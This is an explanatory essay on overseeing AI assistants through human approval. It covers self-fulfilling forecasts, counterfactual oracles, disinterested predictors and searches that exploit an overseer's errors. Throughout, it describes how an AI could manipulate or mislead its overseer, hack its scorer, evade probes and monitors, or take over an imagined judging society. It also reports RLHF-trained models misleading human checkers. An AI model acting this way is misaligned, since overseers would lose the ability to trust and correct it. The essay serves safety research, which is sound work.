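Demski suggests that people could give feedback on the system's hypotheses as well as its answers. They might classify made-up examples set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. For example, Hugh could rate a plan in a story where no ratings file exists. A copy that had learned only to predict the file would have no basis for an answer. But people would need to understand the system's model of the world to give this feedback, and Demski concedes that explaining a learned model in human terms is a large problem in itself.

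### Plans that Hugh cannot understand

Christiano conceded that Hugh's abilities limit the quality of Arthur's decisions. The limit is tighter when Hugh judges plans than when he judges results, because he doesn't need to have read the tax code to see that his refund has arrived. Byrnes imagines an AI working on nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Neither the present human nor an accurate copy of that human has any idea what this means.

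Hugh could reject every plan he doesn't understand, which would be safe but would waste most of what a very capable assistant could do. If he approved such plans on trust, he might approve manipulation without recognising it. Demski lists this as an open problem for approval-directed agents, which have to compete with systems that plan ahead without asking anyone.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands. The commenter reasoned that the AI did not start with the strange concept, so it must have built it from other concepts, some of which may be familiar. If no explanation succeeds, the concept may be nonsense, and the simulated human should reject the plan. This proposal gives Arthur a reason to teach, but it also rewards him for explanations that only seem clear to Hugh.

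Demski suggests another approach, based on how people already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient might trust a distinguished psychiatrist's assessment of their depression more than their own, because of the psychiatrist's training and record of effective treatments. Similarly, Hugh could judge whether Arthur's estimates are likely to track what Hugh cares about, without judging each estimate. Demski stresses that the estimates should match the truth as Hugh conceives of it, not Hugh's own estimates. If Arthur's task were to make his estimates agree with Hugh's, he could do it by fooling Hugh. An expert's record is weaker evidence about a plan unlike anything in the record.

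### What happens when Hugh changes his mind

A rule against changing Hugh could also prevent changes he would be glad of. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. The assistant has to decide which Alice counts as the present one.

Demski describes both options. The assistant can serve Alice as she is at each moment, in which case she gets the burger. Its goal then changes with hers, so it may undo on Friday what it did on Monday, but it is no more inconsistent than she is. It can instead keep serving Alice as she was when she switched it on, which makes it steadier but harder to correct. It might manipulate the later Alice, or stop her from shutting it down, on behalf of the earlier one. Demski adds that a correctly working system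 would do this only if the earlier Alice would endorse it.

Carroll and colleagues show that the permanent standard can go badly wrong. In their model, an assistant can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants to keep seeing them, even if he later stops believing. If the assistant learns its standard while he is a believer, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance.

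Updating the standard to what Bob wants now doesn't necessarily free him. Bob the believer asks for more of the same, so an assistant that serves each present Bob can keep him a believer indefinitely, with his approval at every step. But it has no reason to convert an unwilling Bob, which is an improvement over a system that counts his future satisfaction. In the model, that kind of system accepts a penalty of 100 for the first exposure because Bob then rates each later one at +100, which makes the total positive by the third step.

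We can't determine which Bob is right from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a bored child might refuse piano lessons that the accomplished pianist she becomes would never give up.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight standards for judging an assistant when a person's preferences can change, including the person's first, last and moment-by-moment preferences. All eight either reward some unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The most careful one, which the paper proposes, allows a policy only if every version of the person that could result likes it at least as well as having no assistant. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage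 to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

So the present Hugh's veto does not have to stop his views from changing. He can approve a process without knowing where it will lead, for instance by asking Arthur to show him the best case against his pension plan. But he then depends on Arthur to choose the case, and if he can't recognise a misleading selection, his advance approval covers that too.

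### An ideal society with a copy of the AI inside it

The designers might try to avoid Hugh's limits by choosing a better judge. Demski considers an AI that follows the verdict of an imaginary human society deliberating under ideal conditions. Nobody can simulate such a society in full, so the AI has to estimate what it would decide. The society seems safe from manipulation because it doesn't exist.

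Suppose the imaginary society works out that it is a thought experiment meant to guide decisions in the real world. To understand that world better, it builds a simulation that includes an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations. Because the copy reasons as the real AI does, the real AI can infer that the copy will make the same decision it does. If the real AI decides to take over, so does the copy, and the society's verdict becomes whatever is easiest for the real AI to satisfy. The real AI has then corrupted its own standard without contacting anyone or changing anything in its surroundings.

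Using the present standard does not help here, because the AI has never had the standard itself. It has only a description of a verdict and must estimate the verdict by reasoning, and what it estimates depends on its own choices. The designers could forbid the society to simulate the AI, but Demski is more interested in the general case. Demski's "very hard problem of wireheading" is to say what an AI should do if nothing can rule out manipulation.

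Demski gives time travel as another example, since an AI that could visit the past could alter the "present" human before the judging began. A commenter replied that this depends on how the AI plans. Time travel is a threat if the AI imagines an action first and then works out the human's values in the resulting history. If it instead takes the values from its model of the present before imagining any action, and keeps them fixed while planning, time travel doesn't affect the evaluation.

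### Ignoring one's influence on the standard

The commenter's answer resembles a broader remedy called indifference, in which an agent plans as if its actions had no effect on the standard used to judge them. The AI in Demski's example would treat the ideal society's verdict as fixed, so it would gain nothing by taking over the society. Armstrong gives an example of an indifferent agent that avoids steering what it learns about its own values. Demski tentatively credits Armstrong with the general proposal and describes it as deleting the manipulative causal pathways from the agent's model before the agent decides. This resembles the method, discussed in the last section, of training an agent to ignore effects that pass through people's preferences.

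Somebody must decide which pathways are manipulative before deleting them. If Arthur explains a mortgage to Hugh, the explanation and any flattery in it reach Hugh through the same words. Deleting every pathway from Arthur's words to Hugh's opinions would also stop Arthur from taking the effect of honest advice into account when he plans.

The remedy also depends heavily on what the agent believed beforehand. Demski takes the extreme case of people who adopt any values the AI suggests. Suppose Hugh will become cautious or daring with his pension depending on what Arthur tells him, and Arthur thinks there is a 70% chance that he will recommend caution. With the pathway deleted, Arthur serves Hugh as though Hugh were cautious with probability 0.7 and daring with probability 0.3. These probabilities describe Arthur's expectations about his own advice, not what Hugh wanted before they spoke.

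An agent that reasons from a false model can also make absurd plans. In Demski's example, Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same message from the AI and are equally easy to influence. The AI must not manipulate Sally, so it plans as if she were immune to its influence. It may then prepare for her and Ben to react differently, even though they will react the same way. The AI still influences Sally, but it now predicts the effect less accurately.

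### Pride before an admired person

Byrnes revived the idea because human psychology seems to contain a working example of it. Suppose Alex takes pride in his honesty, and this pride comes from his great admiration for someone whom Byrnes also calls Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's praise and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but as Alex considers it now, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad and he drops it.

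Byrnes attributes the feeling to "Approval Reward", a hypothetical innate part of the brain's reward system that makes people feel good when they picture themselves living up to what someone they admire would want. In this account, the imagined Hugh has the role in Alex's planning that Demski would give the present human. Byrnes treats this as evidence that such an arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is reliable. Byrnes notes that Alex may still trick Hugh if other motives outweigh his pride, and that his pride depends on what he believes Hugh values, about which he may be mistaken.

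The analogy also suggests that an imagined overseer might judge only whether Arthur is being honest, while something else judges his technical ideas. A physicist who admires a cartoon character or a long-dead religious figure can picture them disapproving of a faked result, even though neither could assess a paper on string theory. However, recognising dishonesty sometimes takes technical knowledge.

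In the comments, one reader asked how imagined approval could be kept accurate, because they saw no feedback loop to correct it if it drifted away from what is actually good. An imagined Hugh would share Arthur's mistakes about him, so he couldn't object to them as the real Hugh can. Regular ratings from the real Hugh would correct those mistakes, but Arthur could then influence the person giving the ratings.

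Byrnes replied that the essay contained no plan for aligning AI and that he studies such cases to learn how motivation works, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without copying them. He also denied that pride is a disguised pursuit of future praise, because some people act on their image of themselves when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even that those they care about most will despise them for it. Another commenter wondered whose approval an AI would come to value, and suggested it might value the approval of other copies of itself.

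### Whether reward becomes the aim

The scoring-box story assumes that a system trained on a score ends up pursuing the score. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* questioned whether the problem applies to trained agents that never come to care about reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout and a leading advocate of this view, holds that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, much as a treat strengthens a dog's habit of sitting. An Arthur who earned high ratings for paying bills on time might therefore come to care about paying bills and not about ratings.

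*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, contrasts the views of Turner and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Turner argues that reward becomes an agent's aim only under conditions too narrow to apply to powerful future systems. Gwern replies that reward is the aim for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If Turner is right, designers might do better to instil good values directly than to build a mechanism around a person's judgement.

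Demski worries that feedback on outputs can't discourage trained agents from pursuing reward, but does not claim that they pursue it by definition. Suppose one version of Arthur cares about Hugh's finances and another cares about predicting Hugh's ratings. They behave identically as long as the ratings are accurate. When Hugh makes a mistake, the version that predicts ratings scores higher because it anticipates the mistake. Training on ratings may never produce that version, but if it does appear, the ratings give it no disadvantage.

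The other side replies that if an agent forms its values before it knows anything about its training, those values may already earn most of the available reward. A later tendency to pursue reward for its own sake would then get too little reinforcement to grow. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, arguing that the order in which a neural network sees its training data probably makes little difference. The reply is also weaker for language models, because they read about rewards and ratings in ordinary text before anyone trains them on human approval.

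The same uncertainty affects the proposal to have the present Hugh judge plans. Engineers would have to train that arrangement into a network, and tests against accurate ratings would not show whether they had succeeded. Demski suggests giving feedback on how the system reasons as well as on what it does, and treating no single piece of feedback as conclusive about what people value. Hugh could then tell Arthur that manipulating him comes from misreading the goal, if he can see enough of Arthur's reasoning to notice the mistake.

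## Can the predictor be kept from shaping the person it predicts?

A predictor can gain from influencing Hugh even if it only forecasts his answers. Suppose Arthur shows Hugh a forecast that Hugh will buy a certain bond, and engineers later score the forecast against what Hugh does. If the forecast sways him, it is self-fulfilling, and the predictor gets credit for an answer it helped to produce. The main proposals for preventing this would score the predictor only on answers that its output could not have affected.

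### How a forecast earns credit by coming true

Suppose Hugh has a 50% chance of buying the bond if he sees no forecast. If the predictor announces a probability *q* that he will buy, his actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*q*. The engineers penalize the predictor by (1 − *q*)² if he buys and *q*² if he refuses.

| Announced probability | Hugh's actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
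| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that is still accurate once Hugh has heard it, but it also has the highest expected penalty. The predictor minimizes its expected penalty by announcing 0 or 1, although both are off by 0.2. Either announcement leaves Hugh less evenly divided over buying the bond and therefore easier to predict, so the predictor gains from influencing him even though it has no stake in whether he buys.

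The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. McCarthy stated that condition in 1956, and most work on scoring rules still assumes it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) dropped the condition and found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the announcement, and shows that the forecasts with the best expected scores are generally not fixed points.

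A different scoring rule can sometimes help. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to bring the best forecast as close as desired to a fixed point when there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. In Hugh's case, engineers could give the predictor a reward of *g*(*q*) × (1 + 30(*y* − *q*)), where *q* is the forecast, *g*(*q*) = exp(30*q*) rises very steeply with it, and *y* is 1 if he buys and 0 if he refuses. The best forecast is then 0.55, and Hugh's actual probability of buying is 0.53. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no such scoring rule exists for more than two outcomes, and a rating from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth has eleven outcomes.

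An accurate forecast can also be highly manipulative. If Hugh adopts whatever probability he hears, every forecast is a fixed point, and the expected penalty for a forecast of *q* is *q*(1 − *q*). The predictor can then avoid any penalty by announcing either 0 or 1, and Hugh will do what it predicts.

### Consulting the human on a random few decisions

Christiano proposed a form of supervision in which the person who gives the answer is usually not there. People usually distinguish systems that act alone, systems that do what a human tells them, and systems that a human watches and can overrule. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* adds a system that does what it predicts a human would have told it to do. For each decision that needs human feedback:

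1. The system flips a biased coin that rarely comes up heads.
2. If it lands heads, the system gives Hugh the relevant context and asks for his feedback, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. If it lands tails, nobody asks Hugh.
4. In both cases, the system predicts what Hugh would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.

Christiano valued prediction because it saves human labour and lets Hugh spend an hour on a question that the machine has to settle in a second. The machine doesn't wait for Hugh's answer, so a committee or even a whole electorate could take his place.

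If copies of Arthur make a million decisions and consult Hugh on 1% of them, Hugh provides about 10,000 labels. At ten minutes each, that takes almost 1,700 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. Christiano's example used a rate of 0.001%, which would yield about ten labels. He thought a sophisticated predictor might need very few labels, because it can learn about people from other evidence. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker predictor would need to consult Hugh often.

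Random sampling finds common errors but easily misses rare ones. If Hugh reviews a random 1% of the million decisions, he has a 99% chance of missing a mistake that occurs once. If the mistake occurs 100 times, he has a 37% chance of missing every instance, and if it occurs 300 times, the chance is about 5%. So even if he reviewed 10,000 decisions and approved them all, dozens of others could have been disastrous. When he does see a mistake, his feedback may come too late to stop the payment.

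Christiano makes a stronger claim for sampling in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the cases to label are chosen at random after the system has made its decision, and the system can't predict the choice, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases must therefore behave well on the others. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee. The guarantee prevents Arthur from behaving well only when he expects a review, but it does not cover an error too rare to appear among the labels.

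The design stops a forecast from becoming self-fulfilling through Hugh's answer only if the context he receives leaves the forecast out. Even then, the resulting action can affect him. Suppose Arthur buys the bond on Monday and Hugh reviews the decision on Friday. By then Hugh owns the bond, and people often think better of things they own. Engineers could delay the sampled actions until Hugh has answered, or have him rate an action other than the one Arthur takes, as in decoupled approval.

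Christiano wrote that every form of oversight requires that the system either can't cut the human out or has no motive to, and that a counterfactual loop doesn't fundamentally change this. He did not present the design as a defence against a system trying to escape supervision. He considered the predictor a minor extra point of failure, because the communication channel and the human's own understanding could already fail.

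### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address manipulation by an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer.

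In a small random share of episodes, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. In all other episodes, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. The reward is I(*E*) × *S*(*F*, *o*), where I(*E*) is 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 otherwise, *S* is a proper scoring rule, *F* is the quantity being predicted and *o* is the oracle's answer. Because the answer cannot affect *F* when it is erased, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

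In the bond example, this reverses the incentive shown in the table. In an erased episode, Hugh sees no forecast and buys with probability 0.5. Announcing 0.5 therefore has an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for announcing 0 or 1. A forecast designed to win him over doesn't improve the predictor's score, because the episodes in which he sees the forecast don't count.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the public saw it, each company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those but not in public ones. If it correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, publishing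 that prediction raised the actual profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, but training on erased episodes did not push the network toward it.

This inaccuracy can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want answers that help them prevent what is predicted. If Arthur predicts that Hugh will be overdrawn on the 20th unless someone warns him, Hugh can read the warning and move some money. The paper also proposes erasing answers only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive disappears because the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, even though the answer still affects the actual world.

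The quality of the answers people read depends on what happens in the episodes where the answer is erased. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work learns something useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and gives the result to the scoring system. For the oracle to predict Hugh's considered view of a bond, the designers would likewise have to make sure that he considers the bond carefully without the forecast. The design also assumes that nothing can manipulate the automated scorer.

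### Influence that comes from other answers

An erasure hides one answer but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Suppose Hugh starts out rating five-year bonds at 0.3, and each monthly forecast he reads raises his rating by 0.01. After 60 forecasts he rates them at 0.9. If an erasure hides the next one, he answers 0.9 instead of 0.91, and a perfect counterfactual oracle will predict 0.9. That prediction correctly excludes the effect of the hidden forecast but still reflects the 60 he read. The counterfactual loop has the same weakness, because the Hugh who answers each question has already been exposed to Arthur's previous actions.

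Whether the predictor has a reason to cause this drift depends on how far ahead it looks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to use language models safely as predictors, assumes a myopic model, which does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier. A predictor that looked further ahead could use this month's forecast to make Hugh more predictable next month, when an erasure might make his answer count.

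Other systems can also influence Hugh during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people read the second answer. Its prediction would then depend on the effect of an oracle's answer, which the design was meant to prevent.

The problem grows with the number of systems. If ten firms each run an oracle with independent erasures at a rate of 1%, all ten answers are erased together once in 10²⁰ rounds on average. The rest of the time, each oracle trains on a world that at least one other may have influenced. A commenter on a later discussion of the design suggested that these oracles could learn manipulative predictions from one another unless their owners agreed to use the same random numbers.

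### Ordinary training on random episodes

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, a common way to train a neural network by fitting it to correct answers that someone else provides. Each erasure turns an episode into a training example. Christiano's loop uses the same method to predict a human.

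In this account, the system stores its forecast of Hugh's rating where he can't see it, though he may see the question. Hugh gives his rating, which serves as the label, and a short program measures how far the forecast is from the label. If the forecast is 0.7 and the label is 0.3, the squared error is 0.16, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The system keeps learning while in use, so it can adapt as Hugh's circumstances change, although it might behave badly in the meantime.

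Dai first argued that a program this simple made it impossible for the oracle to cheat on its score, but changed position in a later note. Alex Turner had objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which a capable enough oracle might find a way to affect. Making the machine hard to hack, on this view, amounts to containing a system that is still searching for ways to affect it. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than when people produce the label after seeing the output. Another commenter added that ordinary training would not teach the oracle to hack the machine, and that the main question was what sort of model the training would produce.

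Dai then compared two possible models. One tries to reduce the real distance between its forecast and Hugh's rating, and the other tries to reduce the distance that the program reports. They would behave differently only if they had a chance to hack the program. But even the first model could reduce the real distance by changing Hugh's rating, if it found a way to reach him. The designers therefore need a model that reduces its error while reasoning as though it had no influence on the rating, even when it does. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would easily produce it.

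*Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that training on historical data leaves open whether an oracle will predict the real world or a counterfactual one.

The commenters also disagreed about whether training could produce a far-sighted predictor. One imagined an algorithm that scrambles the network after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. Over a long run, the networks that remain are those that succeed in all later episodes, including any networks that make those episodes easy. The commenter later accepted that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network to reduce its error on the current example. Another said that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise within episodes, at least roughly. A third still thought far-sighted models were plausible, because they might be simpler or easier for training to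 find.

Dai lists further dangers that random episodes don't remove. For example, a hostile government or AI could gain control of the training labels, which is the kind of outside takeover Christiano also feared. The oracle may also predict a human so imperfectly that it imitates someone with different values. Dai therefore thought it misleading of Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as both safe and useful.

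### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, proposes training a predictor that never develops preferences about what its answers cause. Its July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), contrasts this approach with earlier work on containing an oracle that already has goals. The paper calls a predictor disinterested if its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Such a predictor may still predict those outcomes, including the effects of its own answers.

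Their formal version is called consequence-invariance. It uses relabellings σ of the possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every probability in the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ, Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*) for every question *y* and condition *x* where both versions of the question are available. In other words, relabelling futures in a way that leaves the prior unchanged never changes the predictor's answers.

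One example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor's published forecast sets the odds of the next move, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. An accurate predictor could therefore steer the number to 5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever the number is below 5 and a likely fall whenever it is above. Consequence-invariance rules this out. If the predictor pushes the number upwards at −3, it must push it downwards equally hard at 3, because the two positions are mirror images. But it could still pull the number back to 0 from both sides, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on the world having enough such symmetries.

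The goal of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating the prior on a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues require an error measure that is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior. Training may not reward, rank or select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers, which also rules out choosing among saved versions by their later success. Records of the answers' effects can be added to the data only for a new training run.

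The data must also separate facts from what people say. If Hugh types 0.95 for the bond, the system records that he typed it and treats whether the bond is good for him as a separate, unobserved fact. This is meant to stop the predictor from learning to imitate people or say what they want to hear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that current assistants "care" about the consequences of their outputs because they were trained to please.

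Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The relabelling doesn't change the past, so the data stay the same, and the prior stays the same by definition. The posterior is therefore unchanged. A real network only approximates the posterior, so they also prove a limit on how often training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering, even when a filter withholds answers predicted to be harmful.

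The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Predictors are grouped into bands by the size of their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the existence of *C* is assumed and the rest is an average over the bands.

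The strength of the result depends on whether *R* and *C* are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They say neither number can be computed directly in practice. For *R*, they imagine a chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, but only if the predictor wrongly cleared 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together. For *C*, they argue that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. They also assume that the filter would be adequate if it used the exact posterior. They specify how to separate facts from statements but don't supply a finished method.

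The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It is weaker for a single overseer who might change his mind after one misleading forecast, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also applies to only one training run. If Hugh's answers after a year with the predictor are added to the next run's data, the new predictor learns from a Hugh the old one has already influenced.

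When any of several forecasts would come true if announced, honesty also doesn't determine which one the predictor should choose. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to a separate program that must follow explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The forecast still influences Hugh, but people can inspect the rule used to choose it.

### What an uninfluenced person would be

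Someone still has to decide which influences to exclude. A design that always returned to Hugh's unadvised judgment would discard good advice, such as a reminder of the bond's withdrawal penalty, along with any manipulation.

Removing Arthur also doesn't free Hugh from influence, because he might turn to a different chatbot that earns a commission on bonds. The designers could ask what Hugh would think if no oracle had ever existed, but the answer may describe a world where somebody built another one and Hugh followed it.

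Bengio and colleagues use silence as their baseline, comparing the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. They acknowledge that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. For example, if Hugh is about to miss a mortgage payment, saying nothing could harm him more than a clumsy warning would.

The baseline also becomes harder to observe over time. After five years with Arthur, there may be no recent evidence of what Hugh would think without him. A predictor could try to estimate what Hugh would think had he spent those years without Arthur, but there would never be a label to check the estimate against. Erasures avoid this difficulty by measuring a real person, though they remove only one answer.

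Designers may do better to specify which influences they accept than to look for a person free of influence. They could ask how Hugh would rate the bond after reading the contract, checking his accounts and talking to an adviser whom Arthur did not choose. Arbital describes a similar suggestion from Christiano to predict what a person would say if the designers had trained him to oversee the system. Such training is a deliberate influence, which the designers must justify. Hugh would also still have to read Arthur's proposal to rate it, and the proposal could mislead him even if Arthur had never affected him before.

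## Can a proposal mislead the overseer while it is being judged?

Arthur's proposal can mislead the present Hugh as he reads it. This is true whether designers have him judge every plan or consult him on a random few decisions, because either way he has to take in what Arthur has written.

Christiano acknowledged in Arbital's *In defense of maximization* that a proposal can mislead the overseer who is judging it. People want an AI's actions to turn out well, and they use approval as a stand-in for that. The two usually agree but may diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated proposal may be one that Hugh, the overseer, misunderstands, or one that persuades him by exploiting his weaknesses. In the worst case, it compromises his computer as soon as he opens it. Christiano granted that an agent that maximises approval actively looks for such proposals. Taking one step at a time doesn't help,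 because a single misleading proposal is enough to cause harm.

### Why a wider search finds more errors

A wide search exploits Hugh's own rare errors just as it exploits those of a copy of him. Suppose Hugh, like the copy, misjudges 1 proposal in 10,000, rating it 1.0 although it is worth nothing to him. The true worth of the others is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Arthur searches through a set of proposals and carries out the highest-rated one.

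| Proposals searched | Chance of finding a flawed one | Average rating of the winner | Average worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A wider search helps Hugh up to about 100 proposals. After that, the ratings keep rising while the proposals he gets become worse, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would think Arthur was improving. Even if Hugh were careful enough to make a tenth as many of these mistakes, a search through 100,000 proposals would still find one 63% of the time.

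This can happen without Hugh reading 100,000 proposals, because Arthur can test them on the predictor. Making the predictor more accurate doesn't protect Hugh, because it also predicts his mistakes more accurately.

Arthur could search less hard by acting as a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-rated share of its options instead of taking the top one. If he picked from the best-rated 1% of 100,000 proposals, about ten of the roughly 1,000 candidates would be flawed. The chance of a flawed choice would fall to about 1%, and the average worth would be 0.89. Wei Dai, who suggested this remedy in a discussion of Christiano's work, also pointed out that the agent no longer finds the best plans. Hugh loses little here because many proposals are nearly as good as the best, but he would lose much more if one proposal was far better than all the rest.

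### Misleading Hugh without meaning to

Even if Arthur wrote all 100,000 proposals in good faith, the search would still pick one that Hugh misjudges, because that one has the highest rating. Arthur might also mislead Hugh on purpose, by studying him, finding a weakness and writing a proposal to exploit it, but the results in the table don't depend on this.

Dai argued that training can also lead an agent to exploit flaws in its overseer's evaluation. A line of thought that has nothing to do with the overseer may happen to trigger a flaw and earn a high reward, and training then makes that line of thought more common. An overseer who inspects the agent's reasoning for a plan to manipulate them will not find one, because the pressure to exploit the flaw came from the training process.

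Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found evidence that an answer can mislead the person judging it. They trained small language models on human approval in the usual way, without any instruction to deceive, and gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage. People accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it, although its accuracy had barely improved.

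Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small program that looks for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did no better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Probes can sometimes find influences that a model doesn't mention. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes applied after a model had written out its reasoning detected this more reliably than an AI monitor that read the reasoning. But the researchers had planted the hints, so they could train the probes on labelled examples. Nobody can do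 that for a flaw in Hugh's judgement that nobody has noticed. Reading the reasoning may even make things worse, since Howe and Carroll (2025) note in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a faithful record of biased reasoning can still mislead a monitor.

Another researcher replied to Dai that overseers could examine how a model developed. The researcher argued that training changes a model gradually, so engineers could save versions along the way, find the last one the overseer could still judge properly, and retrain from there. This works only if the overseer eventually notices that something is wrong. Dai doubted that training would always be gradual, and added that even a crude search can find every possible attack with enough computing power.

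### Giving Hugh more knowledge and more help

Christiano's main hope was an overseer who is smarter than the agent and can see some of its thinking. Hugh might achieve this with a team of AI assistants and more time than Arthur had. But Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that being smarter isn't always enough. For example, an agent may plagiarise a painting and win praise from an excellent art critic who is smarter than the agent but has never seen the original.

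The essay gives a condition for safe oversight. Let U(*y*) be the true worth of a proposal *y*, and B(*y*) the rating the overseer gives it. Maximising B is as good as maximising U if B is an "efficient estimate" of U relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent knows nothing that would let it predict the overseer's errors. The overseer, Hugh, can be wrong by 0.2 about every savings account as long as the agent, Arthur, can't tell which ones Hugh overrates. If Arthur knows that Hugh never reads the section on fees, the condition fails, however clever Hugh is.

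Even this condition protects Hugh only if Arthur chooses proposals by predicting Hugh's approval. If a search process instead shows Hugh each proposal and keeps the one he rates highest, it will find his errors even if no one could have predicted them.

Christiano suggested giving Hugh help at two stages. Before Hugh opens a proposal, AI systems slightly weaker than Arthur could check it for anything that would damage the rating process, because checking after he opens it may be too late. While he judges the proposal, systems about as capable as Arthur could point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections.

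Hugh could also hear an argument between two agents with rival proposals. In one version, which Christiano described elsewhere, Hugh states how much better proposal *a* is than proposal *a*′. The first agent receives that number, C(*a*, *a*′), and its rival receives −C(*a*, *a*′). If Hugh prefers a savings account to a bond by 0.3, the agent that proposed the account gets 0.3 and the other gets −0.3. Each agent can therefore gain by exposing a flaw in the other's proposal.

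Critics reduce the selection effect but don't remove it. Suppose critics expose 95% of the flawed proposals in the example above. A search through 100,000 proposals finds about ten flawed ones, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets past the critics. This assumes the critics' failures are independent. The chance could be higher if all the critics are copies of Arthur, because they may share the same blind spots.

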